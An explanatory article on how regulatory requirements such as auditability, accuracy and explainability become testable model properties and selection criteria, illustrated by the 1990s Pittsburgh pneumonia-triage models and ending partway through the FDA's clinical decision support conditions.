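# Choosing AI models for regulated decisions: how auditability, accuracy and explainability become safety properties and selection criteria

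## From a domain requirement to a testable property

Lenders, hospitals, drug manufacturers, airlines and public authorities make many of their decisions under special rules. A bank may have to tell an applicant why it refused them. A manufacturer may have to show an inspector how it decided to release a batch. These rules still apply when an organisation gives part of the decision to an artificial intelligence (AI) model, and they limit which models it can use. A rule can allow a simple points-based scorecard but exclude a neural network that makes fewer mistakes. Auditability, accuracy and explainability are among the most common requirements. They are both part of what makes a model safe and grounds for choosing one model over another.

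A *domain requirement* is what a law, regulator, standard or profession demands of a decision, in its own words, such as that it be "traceable" or "reliable". These words are too vague to test a model against, so someone first has to turn them into a property with a definite answer. How they do this can strongly affect which model is chosen. The property then enters the choice either as an *exclusion rule*, which removes a model type whatever its other merits, or as a *weighted criterion*, which counts for or against a model but can be outweighed by other merits.

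Computer scientists know the problem from formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, points out that such a proof is most useful when the specification is good. It also reports that researchers had written surprisingly little about what to specify for a neural network.

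### The models on offer

A loan decision will serve to introduce the main types.

| Model type | How it reaches a loan decision | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | If-then statements, from an expert or a learning program: refuse if debts exceed 40% of income. | Yes, while the list is short |
| Scorecard | Each fact about the applicant earns points, and the lender approves above a cut-off. | Yes |
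| Additive model | A separate curve turns each input into a contribution, and the model adds up the contributions. | Yes, one curve at a time |
| Tree ensemble | Hundreds of decision trees, each a branching set of questions, give partial answers that the model combines. | Any single tree, but hardly the whole |
| Neural network | Layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear step after each, turn the inputs into a score. Training sets the weights, often millions of them. | No |
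| Language model | A very large neural network produces text piece by piece, usually drawing each piece at random from the probabilities it has computed. | No |

Short rule lists, scorecards and additive models are *interpretable models*, which have a structure that a person can read. Large tree ensembles and deep networks, including language models, are *opaque models*, whose computation a person cannot follow directly. Interpretability depends on size as well as type, since a list of ten thousand rules is too long for a person to follow.

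Two other terms apply across the table's categories. A *static model* keeps the same parameters throughout its use. A *deterministic model* returns identical outputs for identical inputs. An ordinary neural network can be both, because after training it computes a function of its input. A language model that draws its words at random is static but not deterministic.

### Auditability, transparency and explainability

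People often confuse auditability, transparency and explainability. A system is *auditable* if an independent party can examine it, reconstruct its decisions and test them. It is *transparent* if information is available about its design, its data and how its owner uses the system. It is *explainable* if a specified audience can get the reasons for an output in a form it can use.

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) argue in *Can AI be Auditable?* that auditability depends on such things as documentation, traceable data and access to logs, and that a system can have it "regardless of whether the system is inherently transparent or explainable". For example, a lender that freezes its neural network, keeps every version and records every application has an auditable system, even though nobody can explain it. If a lender uses a one-page scorecard but keeps no records, its system is explainable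 but not auditable.

The separation is not complete, though. Verma and colleagues also list the opacity of complex models among the technical barriers to auditing. Both claims can be true. An auditor with a frozen copy of an opaque model can run a million invented applicants through it and discover that it penalises a certain postcode. It is much harder to establish from outside why the model does so, or where else it might do something similar.

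The three properties also differ in how easily a rule-maker can define them precisely. The European Union's AI Act has articles on technical documentation and on logs, which an engineer can turn into a specification fairly easily. Verma and colleagues report that the Act gives no specific techniques or rules for achieving explainability in an audit, which leaves different parties to interpret the requirement differently.

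An audit also needs a predefined set of standards to measure the system's behaviour against, as Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. They distinguish audit, which looks at outcomes, mostly after deployment, from assurance, which also looks at the process that produced the system and continues throughout the system's life. They tried their assurance procedure on a document-tagging tool in a private firm and a housing assistance allocation tool in a public agency. Assurance can cover things that no test of a finished model can reveal, such as who chose the training data. But Kim and colleagues take it as widely accepted that a better process causes better outcomes. They do not try to establish this, and say that a rigorous demonstration would need long studies across several domains. A regulator who inspects only the process is therefore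 relying on that assumption, and still needs properties that can be tested on the system itself.

### Two meanings of "safety"

In engineering, a *safety requirement* derives from a named hazard. Seshia and colleagues describe an automatic emergency brake in which a neural network detects obstacles in camera images and a controller applies the brakes. The hazard is a collision, so the requirement is that while the vehicle is moving, its distance from every object stays above some minimum Δ.

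> at every moment: moving ⇒ distance > Δ

This requirement applies to the car. The network inside it only has to recognise objects, and Seshia and colleagues think it very hard, if not impossible, to write a formal specification for a task that imitates human perception. The network's mistakes also don't all matter equally, since confusing a litter bin with a postbox has no effect on whether the car should stop. Anyone who wants to impose a safety requirement on a model alone may therefore be unable to state it precisely, and have to impose it on the whole system instead.

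In formal verification the word has a different sense, and it need not involve danger at all. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences, namely the acceptable ones. A *safety property* stipulates that some "bad thing" never happens. Writing σ for a run and σ[..i] for its opening stretch up to point i, a property P is a safety property if, for every run σ:

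> σ violates P ⇒ there is a point i such that every continuation of σ[..i] also violates P

A violation of a safety property occurs at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair it. Alpern and Schneider conclude that a safety property can therefore never require that something eventually happen. Such requirements are *liveness properties*, which any unfinished run can still satisfy. They also prove that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property, so a requirement that mixes the two can always be separated into them.

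The two senses coincide in the braking rule, which comes from a hazard and whose violation is visible at a definite moment. Other rules fit only one sense. Serving customers strictly in order of arrival is one of Alpern and Schneider's examples of a safety property, but nobody gets hurt if it fails. "Every alarm on the ward eventually gets an answer" comes from a hazard but is a liveness property. An inspector can never record a violation of it, because however long an alarm has been ringing, someone may still come. If the rule instead gives the staff two minutes to answer, reaching the end of the second minute without an answer is a bad thing in the required sense, and the inspector can record it.

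### Properties that no single run can settle

Some requirements concern how a system treats one case compared with another. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, developed a theory of these, starting from computer security. Secrecy is an example, because whether an output leaks a secret depends on what the system would have output had the secret been different. A property of runs is a set of acceptable runs, while a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, each represented as a set of runs. Any ordinary property can be restated as a hyperproperty, but Seshia and colleagues usefully reserve the term for properties that an observer can judge only by comparing several runs. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, counts requirements about information flow, knowledge and robustness as hyperproperties.

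For many hyperproperties, an observer can still catch a bad thing, but it consists of several runs taken together. If at most k runs are enough to show the violation, Clarkson and Schneider call the hyperproperty k-safety. To check it, they treat k copies of the system as one larger system. The k-safety hyperproperty then becomes an ordinary safety property of the larger system, and the usual methods of proof apply. Properties of pairs of runs need only two copies, which is why Seshia and colleagues consider them not much harder, in theory, to verify or test than ordinary properties.

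Requirements that compare cases are hard to formalize correctly. For example, the legal maxim that like cases should be treated alike becomes too strict if it is written as a rule that any two close inputs must receive the same class. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, explain that if this rule holds everywhere, one can move in small steps from any approved applicant to any refused one without the class ever changing. Every applicant must then get the same answer, so the rule excludes every model that makes any distinctions. Boetius and Leue discuss two repairs, both of which are reasonable readings of the maxim. The rule can limit how far a *score* may move between close inputs, or it can let the model mark cases near the boundary as uncertain and exempt them.

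### Five requirements written out

*A complete decision log.* Let d stand for a decision:

> for every d and every moment i: d goes out at i ⇒ a record of d exists at some earlier moment

The requirement that no decision leaves the system without a record is a safety property of one run. A single unrecorded decision violates it, and a late entry does not undo the violation. The wording "all decisions shall be logged" instead states a liveness property, because it sets no deadline and a firm with an empty log can still say it will add the entries later. To establish the safety property, an engineer can build a gate that holds each decision until the log store confirms the entry, and then show that no step of the program bypasses the gate. Alpern and Schneider call this an invariance argument. It concerns only the gate, so the logging requirement by itself does not rule out any type of model.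 A complete record contains whatever an auditor will need to reconstruct the decision, which seems to include at least the input, the output, the time and the model version.

*Determinism.* Here the formula compares two runs:

> for all runs r₁, r₂: input(r₁) = input(r₂) ⇒ output(r₁) = output(r₂)

Clarkson and Schneider classify a closely related property, that a system must look deterministic to a user without security clearance, as a safety hyperproperty. A pair of runs can refute it, but a single run cannot. Repeated runs that agree are only statistical support, and anything stronger requires someone to examine the software and rule out every source of randomness. Whether a system is deterministic also depends on what counts as input. Suppose a lender updates its model on Tuesday, and the same application fails on Monday and succeeds on Wednesday. The system is still deterministic if the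 input includes the model version, but if the input is only the application, only a static model can pass. A regulator who requires determinism therefore has to specify what the input includes. Even then, a deterministic model may give the same wrong answer every time.

*Monotonicity.* Raising a given input may move the output in one direction only. Seshia and colleagues use the example of income. If two applicants are alike in everything else and one earns more, the higher earner should get the loan if the other does. With f for the model and x₁ ≼ x₂ for "alike in all else, and the second earns at least as much":

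> for all x₁, x₂: x₁ ≼ x₂ ⇒ f(x₁) ≤ f(x₂)

This property also concerns pairs of inputs, and a single pair that violates it is enough to disprove it. How to show that it holds depends heavily on the model. In a scorecard, one can check the column of points for income, and in an additive model, the income curve. A neural network has neither, but Boetius and Leue show how to check the property with existing verification programs. They place a small auxiliary network in front of two copies of the model. It accepts any two inputs and rearranges them so that the lower value of the chosen feature goes to one copy and the higher value to the other. A second auxiliary network subtracts the two outputs and returns a non-negative number exactly when they are in the right order. The designer sets the weights of both auxiliary networks by hand, so they express the requirement exactly. A sound and complete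 verifier then either proves the property for every pair within the permitted range of inputs or finds a counterexample. Boetius and Leue infer from other researchers' success with global robustness and individual fairness that such proofs are feasible in practice.

Their formula, as printed, also shows how a condition can be lost when a requirement is translated into mathematics. It orders the two inputs by the chosen feature but lets all the other features differ. If the chosen feature is income, two applicants with equal incomes and very different debts each earn at least as much as the other. Read literally, the formula then requires the model to give them equal outputs, so a model that satisfied it could use only income. To express "all else being equal", the formula must also require the two inputs to match on every other feature.

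*Accuracy.* This is a statistical claim, and it is incomplete until someone names a population. With D for the population, y for the right answer and ε for the error rate that the rule tolerates:

> the probability, over cases (x, y) drawn from D, that f(x) ≠ y is at most ε

No finite set of runs can refute this outright. Clarkson and Schneider point out that the same is true of a system's mean response time, because enough quick responses can still bring the mean down, however slow the system has been so far. The evidence therefore has to be a sample and a confidence level.

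The simplest case is a test without a single failure. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n independent cases all come out right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this formula, for n above 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that they never would. A surgeon who has done 31 operations without that complication could still have a complication rate of nearly 1 in 10. To support an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 cases without an error.

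A sample of 3,000 cases is enough only if the model makes no errors. A single error raises the required sample to roughly 4,700. Even a model with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the permitted rate, has about a one-in-four chance of making at least one error in 3,000 cases. The bound is also a poor way to compare models. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule of three is pessimistic, that combining several probabilities compounds the pessimism, and that comparisons based on the rule can be incoherent. If one model has passed 300 tests without error and another 3,000, their bounds differ by a factor of ten, but the whole difference may come from how much each was tested.

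A testable property needs to define its population as carefully as its numerical threshold. Many theoretical guarantees for learned models hold only if the cases in use come from the same distribution as the training data, and Seshia and colleagues treat this assumption as a specification in its own right. Clarkson and Schneider prove that a safety hyperproperty still holds when some of a system's runs are removed, so a model that is monotone for all applicants is also monotone for applicants under 25. The same is not true of an average error rate. A model can err once in 1,000 cases overall and once in 50 among the under-25s, if there are few enough of them. To support the figure of 1 in 1,000 separately in each of ten age bands, a lender needs about 3,000 error-free cases per band, or 30,000 in all.

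*Explainability.* The last formula, unlike the others, has to name an audience:

> e explains f(x) to audience A ⇔ e is faithful to the computation of f(x), and A can use e

*Faithfulness* is how far an explanation matches the computation that produced the output. Explainability also depends on the audience, which records of the model's runs don't include. It is therefore a relation between model, explanation and audience, and calling a model "explainable" is incomplete without saying to whom. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) attributes the lack of an agreed definition to the fact that several communities have a stake in AI systems and each wants something different from an explanation. *Explainable software systems* (Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, 2022) classes explainability as a non-functional requirement, the software engineering term for a requirement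 on how well a system works rather than what it does.

### What kind of explanation?

A requirement to explain needs more detail before anyone can test it. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018; reposted 2026) gives three dimensions for specifying it.

*Source* is where the explanatory information comes from. An introspective explanation comes from the process that made the decision. A post-hoc rationalisation, usually called a *post-hoc explanation*, comes from a second method that explains the output afterwards. Sheh and Monteath observe that many explanations can fit a given decision, but only one matches what the system did. A user may be unable to tell which kind of explanation they have been given.

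*Depth* separates explanations that cover only the finished model from those that trace its behavior back to training. The shallower kind has two grades. A heat map over an image shows which attributes mattered, while a decision tree also shows how they mattered. An investigator would want the deeper kind after a serious failure. Sheh and Monteath imagine a military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. Its operators would want to know which pixels were responsible and also what in the training led to the error, because the cause may suggest where the system will make the same error again.

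An explanation's *scope* is whether it justifies a particular decision or teaches someone how the system decides in general, for example by showing how much an attribute would have to change to alter the answer.

Different uses call for different combinations. For a household robot that has to explain an odd route, Sheh and Monteath accept a plausible story. For forensic and compliance work, they want introspective explanations that reach back to training, and they advise extreme caution with any technique that does not readily provide them. They defend this demanding standard with arguments but no experiment, and they leave the measurement of explanations to future work. The scheme is very useful as a checklist for a vague requirement, but it does not contain a test.

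A test would need two parts. The first checks whether the explanation is faithful to the model, by changing the input in a way the explanation implies should matter and seeing whether the output changes. The second checks whether the audience understands the explanations, by giving loan officers a set of them and asking the officers to predict the model's next decisions. Neither result can replace the other, since officers may perfectly understand an explanation that has little to do with the model.

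Sheh and Monteath also warn that choosing an interpretable type of model is not enough. Suppose the sensible policy is to approve whenever income exceeds debts, which is a single diagonal line on a chart of income against debts. A decision tree that can split on only one variable at a time has to approximate that line with a staircase of if-then rules. Each step is readable, and the path through them is traceable and deterministic, but in their view a person learns no more from the whole tree than from the weights of a neural network. Adding the difference between income and debts as an input would fix this. A rule that accepts any decision tree would therefore accept some that explain nothing.

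### Taking one phrase from wording to criterion

A rule about model choice can be traced through five stages: its wording, the hazard it guards against or the right it protects, the model property to be tested, the test, and the resulting exclusion rule or weighted criterion. People tend to rush the second stage, but they need to know the rule's purpose to choose between competing readings of the wording and to judge later whether the rule worked.

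A typical requirement, "Decisions must be traceable", may guard against a hazard. For example, a lender discovers in June that the model version it used in March misread certain incomes, and it has to find everyone affected. To do this, it needs the log described above, with the model version in every record. The test is to cut the connection to the log store and see whether the system stops issuing decisions, then to draw past decisions at random and look for their records. Any type of model can pass, including a language model. The drawback is lower availability, since the lender can't make decisions while its log is down.

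The same phrase may instead protect an applicant's right to have a disputed decision re-examined, in which case the record must contain enough to run the decision again. The property to test is then determinism, meaning that the model always produces the same output when given everything in the record as input. An auditor replays stored decisions and compares the outputs, and 3,000 replays without a mismatch support the claim that at most 1 decision in 1,000 would fail to replay. This requirement rules out a model that makes random draws without recording them. It also rules out a model that keeps learning in use, unless the lender stores the parameters behind each decision.

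Or the phrase may protect the applicant's right to contest the *grounds* of a refusal. It then requires an explanation, which in Sheh and Monteath's terms must be introspective, justify the particular decision and convey how the attributes mattered. Even a perfect log or replay does not provide this, and an opaque model will generally fail unless the authority accepts a post-hoc explanation instead.

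Whether a property should become an exclusion rule or a weighted criterion depends partly on the kind of property. A single missing record shows that logging is incomplete, and a single mismatched pair of outputs for the same input shows that a model is not deterministic, so both properties suit exclusion rules. Error rates and the quality of explanations vary by degree, so a regulator can turn them into exclusion rules only by choosing a threshold. Choosing 1 in 1,000 over 1 in 500, for example, needs a justification from outside the formula. If nobody can give one, it is more honest to use a weighted criterion.

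## Pneumonia triage: a more accurate neural network set aside as unsafe

In the mid-1990s, a project based at the University of Pittsburgh aimed to predict which patients with pneumonia could safely be treated at home. Hospital care cost many times more, and patients with mild pneumonia would usually be more comfortable at home. A doctor unsure about a patient would consult a model that estimated the risk from information the emergency department already had. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, wrote that the ideal model would need only a few findings and be simple enough for a physician to work out on paper.

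The project's first dataset covered 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of them died. The records included about 46 findings, such as age, temperature, blood tests and whether the patient had asthma.

Ambrosino and colleagues used these records to train a program that learns if-then rules, and their results show why overall accuracy was the wrong thing to maximise. The most accurate version was right about 90% of patients, but it called almost everyone low-risk, including 422 of the 451 test patients who died. The project's clinicians wanted a death rate of no more than about 1% among patients called low-risk. To meet that limit, Ambrosino and colleagues penalised a missed death 30 times as heavily as a false alarm. The resulting rules met the limit and called 35% of patients low-risk, but their overall accuracy was only 45%.

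*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model on the same records. One was logistic regression, a standard method in medical studies. It multiplies each finding by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, so it works much like a scorecard. Another was a neural network with about 600 weights.

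On the project's second, smaller dataset, a more elaborate network came first among 11 models, as Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) report in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*. During training, this network learned to predict each patient's length of stay and hospital bill as well as the medical outcome. Nobody knows those figures when a patient arrives, so they can't serve as inputs. But a long stay suggests that a patient who recovered had been in some danger, which a record of recovery alone does not show.

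### The asthma rule

Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, published the best-known part of the story two decades later with Lou and colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). According to the paper, the rule learner had found in one of the datasets that patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia than other patients.

The rule was true of the data because, according to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model that used this pattern to decide who should go home would have denied asthma patients the treatment that lowered their death rate.

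The team assumed that the neural network had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They could have repaired this by deleting the asthma input, for example, or retraining without asthma patients, but they decided against using the network on patients because they could not tell what else it had learned. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a hypothetical example. If pregnant women with pneumonia had also received unusually aggressive care, the network might have recommended sending them home, and nobody would have known. The team went ahead only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression. Logistic regression had learned the same pattern about asthma, but correcting it meant changing a single weight.

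The reports from 1995, 1997 and 2005 don't mention the asthma rule, so the account of the decision relies on the memory of people who were there. The pattern itself is better supported, since Caruana and colleagues found it again in 2015 when they trained a new model on the 14,199 patients. Intensive care is a very plausible explanation for the pattern, but they do not test it against treatment records. They also give no test showing that the network had learned the rule, although it would be surprising if it had not.

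All the patients in the 1997 study were in hospital, so Cooper and colleagues had to assume that anyone with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They recognised this weakness at the time, but noted that the ideal remedy, randomly assigning patients to home or hospital, would be unethical. The assumption fails for patients with asthma.

### How much accuracy did the team give up?

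Caruana and colleagues say that the network beat logistic regression by a wide margin on one dataset, with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.86 compared with 0.77. However, their own table gives logistic regression an AUC of 0.843. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

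The two figures for logistic regression come from different patients and different outcomes.

| | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 14,199, all in hospital | 2,287, in hospital and at home |
| Outcome | Death in hospital | Death within 30 days, a severe complication, or intensive care for certain emergencies |
| Training and test cases | 9,847 and 4,352 | 1,601 and 686 |
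| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.774 |
| Best neural network | About 0.02 higher | 0.863 |

Even on the second dataset, the score of 0.774 understates how well logistic regression could do. It had scored about 0.83 with only 800 or 1,200 training cases, but its score fell when the researchers gave it all 1,601. The 2005 study suggests that the method of selecting variables may have caused the drop. That seems likely, since the final model had 102 variables and, if the training cases resembled the test cases, fewer than 200 training patients had a bad outcome. The network's lead over the versions trained on fewer cases was between 0.03 and 0.04. The rule learner scored 0.851, which was not significantly worse than the network.

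On the first dataset the lead was smaller still. The 1997 study measured what mattered to the clinicians, namely how many patients died among those whom a model expected to survive. The error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other, and none differed significantly from that of logistic regression. Cooper and colleagues calculated that a future study would need at least 27,000 patients, and for some comparisons more than two million, to establish a difference. (Logistic regression did have one unfair advantage, because its developers had used the test cases as well as the training cases when they chose its variables.)

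The neural network was probably somewhat more accurate, but on the larger dataset its advantage was too small to detect with 4,352 test patients. The published figures do not support the common claim that choosing safety in this case meant giving up a great deal of accuracy.

Small differences could still matter across a whole country. The 2005 study estimated that the network would have admitted 43% of the test patients, compared with the 59% doctors had admitted, and that such a reduction across American emergency departments would save patients and insurers about $1.5 billion a year at 1994 prices. The estimate assumes that the 394 patients the network would have sent home would have fared the same there, but 132 of them had been in hospital. The broader definition of a bad outcome gives some protection against the asthma error because it includes patients who survived respiratory failure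 in intensive care, who previously counted as successes, but it doesn't protect patients whom good ordinary hospital care kept from getting that ill.

### A model that a doctor can read and edit

Caruana and colleagues wanted to show that a model could match the accuracy of the opaque ones and still be safe to inspect. They used an additive model with pairwise terms:

> log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

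Here β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve for one finding, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for two findings together, which a doctor can view as a heat map. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs. The training procedure first fit the curves, using many small decision trees. It then ranked all 1,035 possible pairs by how much each would reduce the remaining error and kept the best ten, which made 56 terms in all.

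A baseline risk of 10% corresponds to log-odds of about −2.2. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1 to the log-odds, which raises the risk to at least about 23%.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths (AUC) | Readmission within 30 days (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest (a tree ensemble) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (a tree ensemble) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
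| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The table does not include a neural network. The old network reportedly scored 0.02 higher than logistic regression, which would put it at about 0.86, the same as the additive model with pairs.

A doctor who looks through the 56 graphs will find one that wrongly shows asthma lowering the risk. Two simple repairs are to delete the asthma term or redraw its graph so that asthma raises the risk. Training centres every term on zero, so deleting one does not shift the average prediction. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes a third option, adding a feature closely correlated with asthma and retraining, after which the asthma term by itself would probably show a higher risk.

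These repairs have drawbacks. A model without its asthma term may still learn part of the pattern from wheezing, which is also among the findings. The doctor can't determine from the data how high to redraw the graph, so the new value has to come from medical knowledge. The repaired model will probably score worse on the test set, because the test patients with asthma also received intensive care and survived. Choosing between the two versions by AUC would therefore probably favor the dangerous one.

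### Finding errors that nobody thought to look for

The safety property here is a reviewer's ability to find and correct a pattern that is true of the data but dangerous in use. In a talk, Caruana (2017) ruled out models that lack this property. He said that even a hypothetical model with data on a million patients and an AUC of 0.95 would not be safe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it.

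Correcting a known error does not require an interpretable model. Once someone suspects asthma, the requirement is an ordinary monotonicity property:

> for all x, x′ alike except that only x′ has asthma: risk(x) ≤ risk(x′)

An engineer can test how any network treats asthma by switching the asthma entry in every record and watching the output. With only 46 findings, the Pittsburgh team could have tested each in turn, but they could not have ruled out dangerous effects from combinations of findings. In a neural network, the effect of asthma may depend on age, blood pressure and every other finding, so a finding that looks harmless on average may produce dangerous predictions for a few patients. In the additive model, the graph for asthma shows its whole effect, apart from any of the ten pairs that include it, and a reviewer can see everything the model can do by reading all 56 terms.

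People can miss a model's faults even when they can read all of it. The 2015 model also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease and to patients with a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that, as with asthma, the cause is earlier or more aggressive care. The 1990s team had readable models of the same patients and did not recognise either problem. The models' size may be part of the reason, since the rule sets in the 1997 study had between 90 and 427 rules.

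Size is a much bigger obstacle in the hospital readmission model, which Caruana and colleagues trained on about 196,000 patients with nearly 4,000 features each. The model has more than 4,000 terms, too many for a doctor to read. For each patient, the researchers sort the terms, starting with those that raise the risk most, and show the first six. This helps explain why a patient got a high score, but it is a poor way to catch another error like the asthma rule, because a term that wrongly lowers the risk will be at the bottom of the list.

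### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case against opaque models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones on carefully prepared, structured data with meaningful features, such as criminal records or blood tests. For such data, she thinks the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is largely a myth. Interpretable models can even be more accurate, because their developers notice faults in the data and fix them.

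Caruana and colleagues found such a fault in the pneumonia study when they traced the strange shape of the heart rate graph to the records. The database used 0 for any heart rate that was normal or missing, which was the case for 91% of the patients.

Rudin also rejects the usual compromise of keeping the opaque model and adding a post-hoc explanation. An explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it, and any other explanation is wrong for some cases, but the user does not know which.

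Her argument that a good interpretable model will usually exist depends on the *Rashomon set*. The name goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman, who borrowed it in 2001 from a Japanese film in which several witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. For a class of models F, a measure of error L and a small tolerance ε, the set contains every model that is nearly as good as the best one, f*:

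> R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

If this set is large, at least one of its many different models is probably simple. Nobody can list the whole set for most problems, but *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2022) suggests that when several very different learning methods reach similar accuracy, the set is probably large and a search for a simpler model is likely to be worthwhile.

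The pneumonia data show that sign clearly, with eight methods within one percentage point of each other. They also show that equally accurate models can fail on different patients. The 1997 study compared five of the models at the setting where each predicted survival for about 40% of patients. Of the patients who died, 53 had been predicted to survive by at least one of the five models. All five were wrong about only seven of these patients, while for 21 of them only one model was wrong. Choosing among models with nearly the same score therefore decides which patients are put in danger, and the score doesn't show which patients those are.

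According to this argument, a simple and accurate model is likely but not guaranteed to exist. Finding the best short rule list can also be very hard computationally, and Rudin accepts that interpretable models may take more work and expertise to build. Her two policy proposals allow for this. The stronger would forbid opaque models in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require developers to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives alongside that of their opaque model. Both depend on a serious attempt to build an interpretable model, and a vendor who would rather sell an opaque one has little reason to try hard.

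Comparisons across many datasets mostly support Rudin's position for tabular data. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) tested seven kinds of additive model against seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability for tabular data. This is a general pattern, so a bank or hospital still has to run the comparison on its own data.

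### Medicine's tested but unexplained treatments

The philosopher Alex John London defends opaque models in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and lithium for decades. Medicine's causal theories are often incomplete, and plausible explanations have repeatedly supported treatments that turned out not to help. London argues that in such a field, showing by careful testing that something works can matter more than explaining how. He wants regulators to require evidence of a system's accuracy for a specific task and to restrict its use to that task.

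This is a serious objection to any rule that excludes opaque models outright, but it is a weaker defense of the Pittsburgh network. Researchers established what aspirin does by giving it to people and observing the results. The network had been tested only on predicting what happened to patients whose treatment other people had already chosen, so by London's own standard it had not yet passed the relevant test.

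The 1997 study described a trial that would have been relevant, in which researchers would give a random selection of doctors access to the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. The 2005 study cites a similar controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving doctors the output of a mortality model reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients.

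A trial can show things that reading a model cannot, such as whether doctors follow its advice, but it gives little information about rare groups. Suppose 2% of the patients in a trial of that size were pregnant, or about 35 women. If none of them died, the rule of three would still allow a death rate of almost 9%. If the data included pregnancy, a doctor reading the additive model would only need to look at its graph. The Pittsburgh team also faced an ethical problem before any trial, because they had to decide whether to start one with a model they already suspected of having hidden, dangerous errors. Where a readable model is available, reading it first and then running the trial would satisfy both Rudin's concern and London's.

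### Images, and new models for tables

Deep networks often have a large advantage over additive models on images. According to *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, additive models succeed only on data with a moderate number of *semantic* features, meaning inputs that each stand for something a person understands, such as a patient's temperature. A single pixel of an X-ray is not a semantic feature, and a curve showing how its brightness affects the risk of death would be useless to a doctor and to the model.

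The pneumonia models avoided this difficulty because people had already read the X-rays. Their seven X-ray inputs were yes-or-no findings, such as fluid around the lung or a collapsed lobe. A fully automated system can also separate reading the image from making the prediction. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues trained a network to recognise clinical features in knee X-rays, such as bone spurs, and a second stage to grade the arthritis from those features alone. The system's accuracy was competitive with an ordinary network's. A doctor can check the listed features against the image and correct them, although how the network gets from pixels to features remains opaque.

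Interpretable models may also be falling behind on tabular data. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, presented TabPFN, a large neural network pretrained on millions of artificial datasets. Given a table of past cases and new ones, it predicts the new outcomes without further training. The researchers report that it beat all earlier methods by a wide margin on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. The pneumonia training set from the 1990s, with 9,847 patients, is just within that range.

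If results like these hold up in medical use, a hospital that insists on a readable model may give up more accuracy than the Pittsburgh team did. TabPFN would also be harder to review, because it computes its predictions afresh from whatever table it receives, so there is no asthma weight to change or asthma curve to redraw. And because it extracts patterns from the table more efficiently, its predictions would very probably reflect the survival of the asthma patients in the data.

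## Clinical decision software: a doctor must be able to check the basis

A developer who wanted to sell one of the Pittsburgh pneumonia models to American hospitals today would first have to determine whether it is legally a medical device. A device may need clearance or approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale. In December 2016 Congress excluded some *clinical decision support* software, which helps clinicians choose a diagnosis or treatment, from the definition of a device. The exemption, in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, has four conditions, one of which is that the clinician can independently review the basis of the software's recommendation. An opaque product can therefore still be sold, but it may need FDA clearance or approval first.

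### The four conditions

Software has to meet all four conditions. The FDA explains how it interprets them in nonbinding guidance, most recently *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

The software must not process a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a signal or pattern from equipment that measures the body. The FDA treats repeated measurements as a pattern, so the software may use a single blood glucose result from a laboratory but not the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor.

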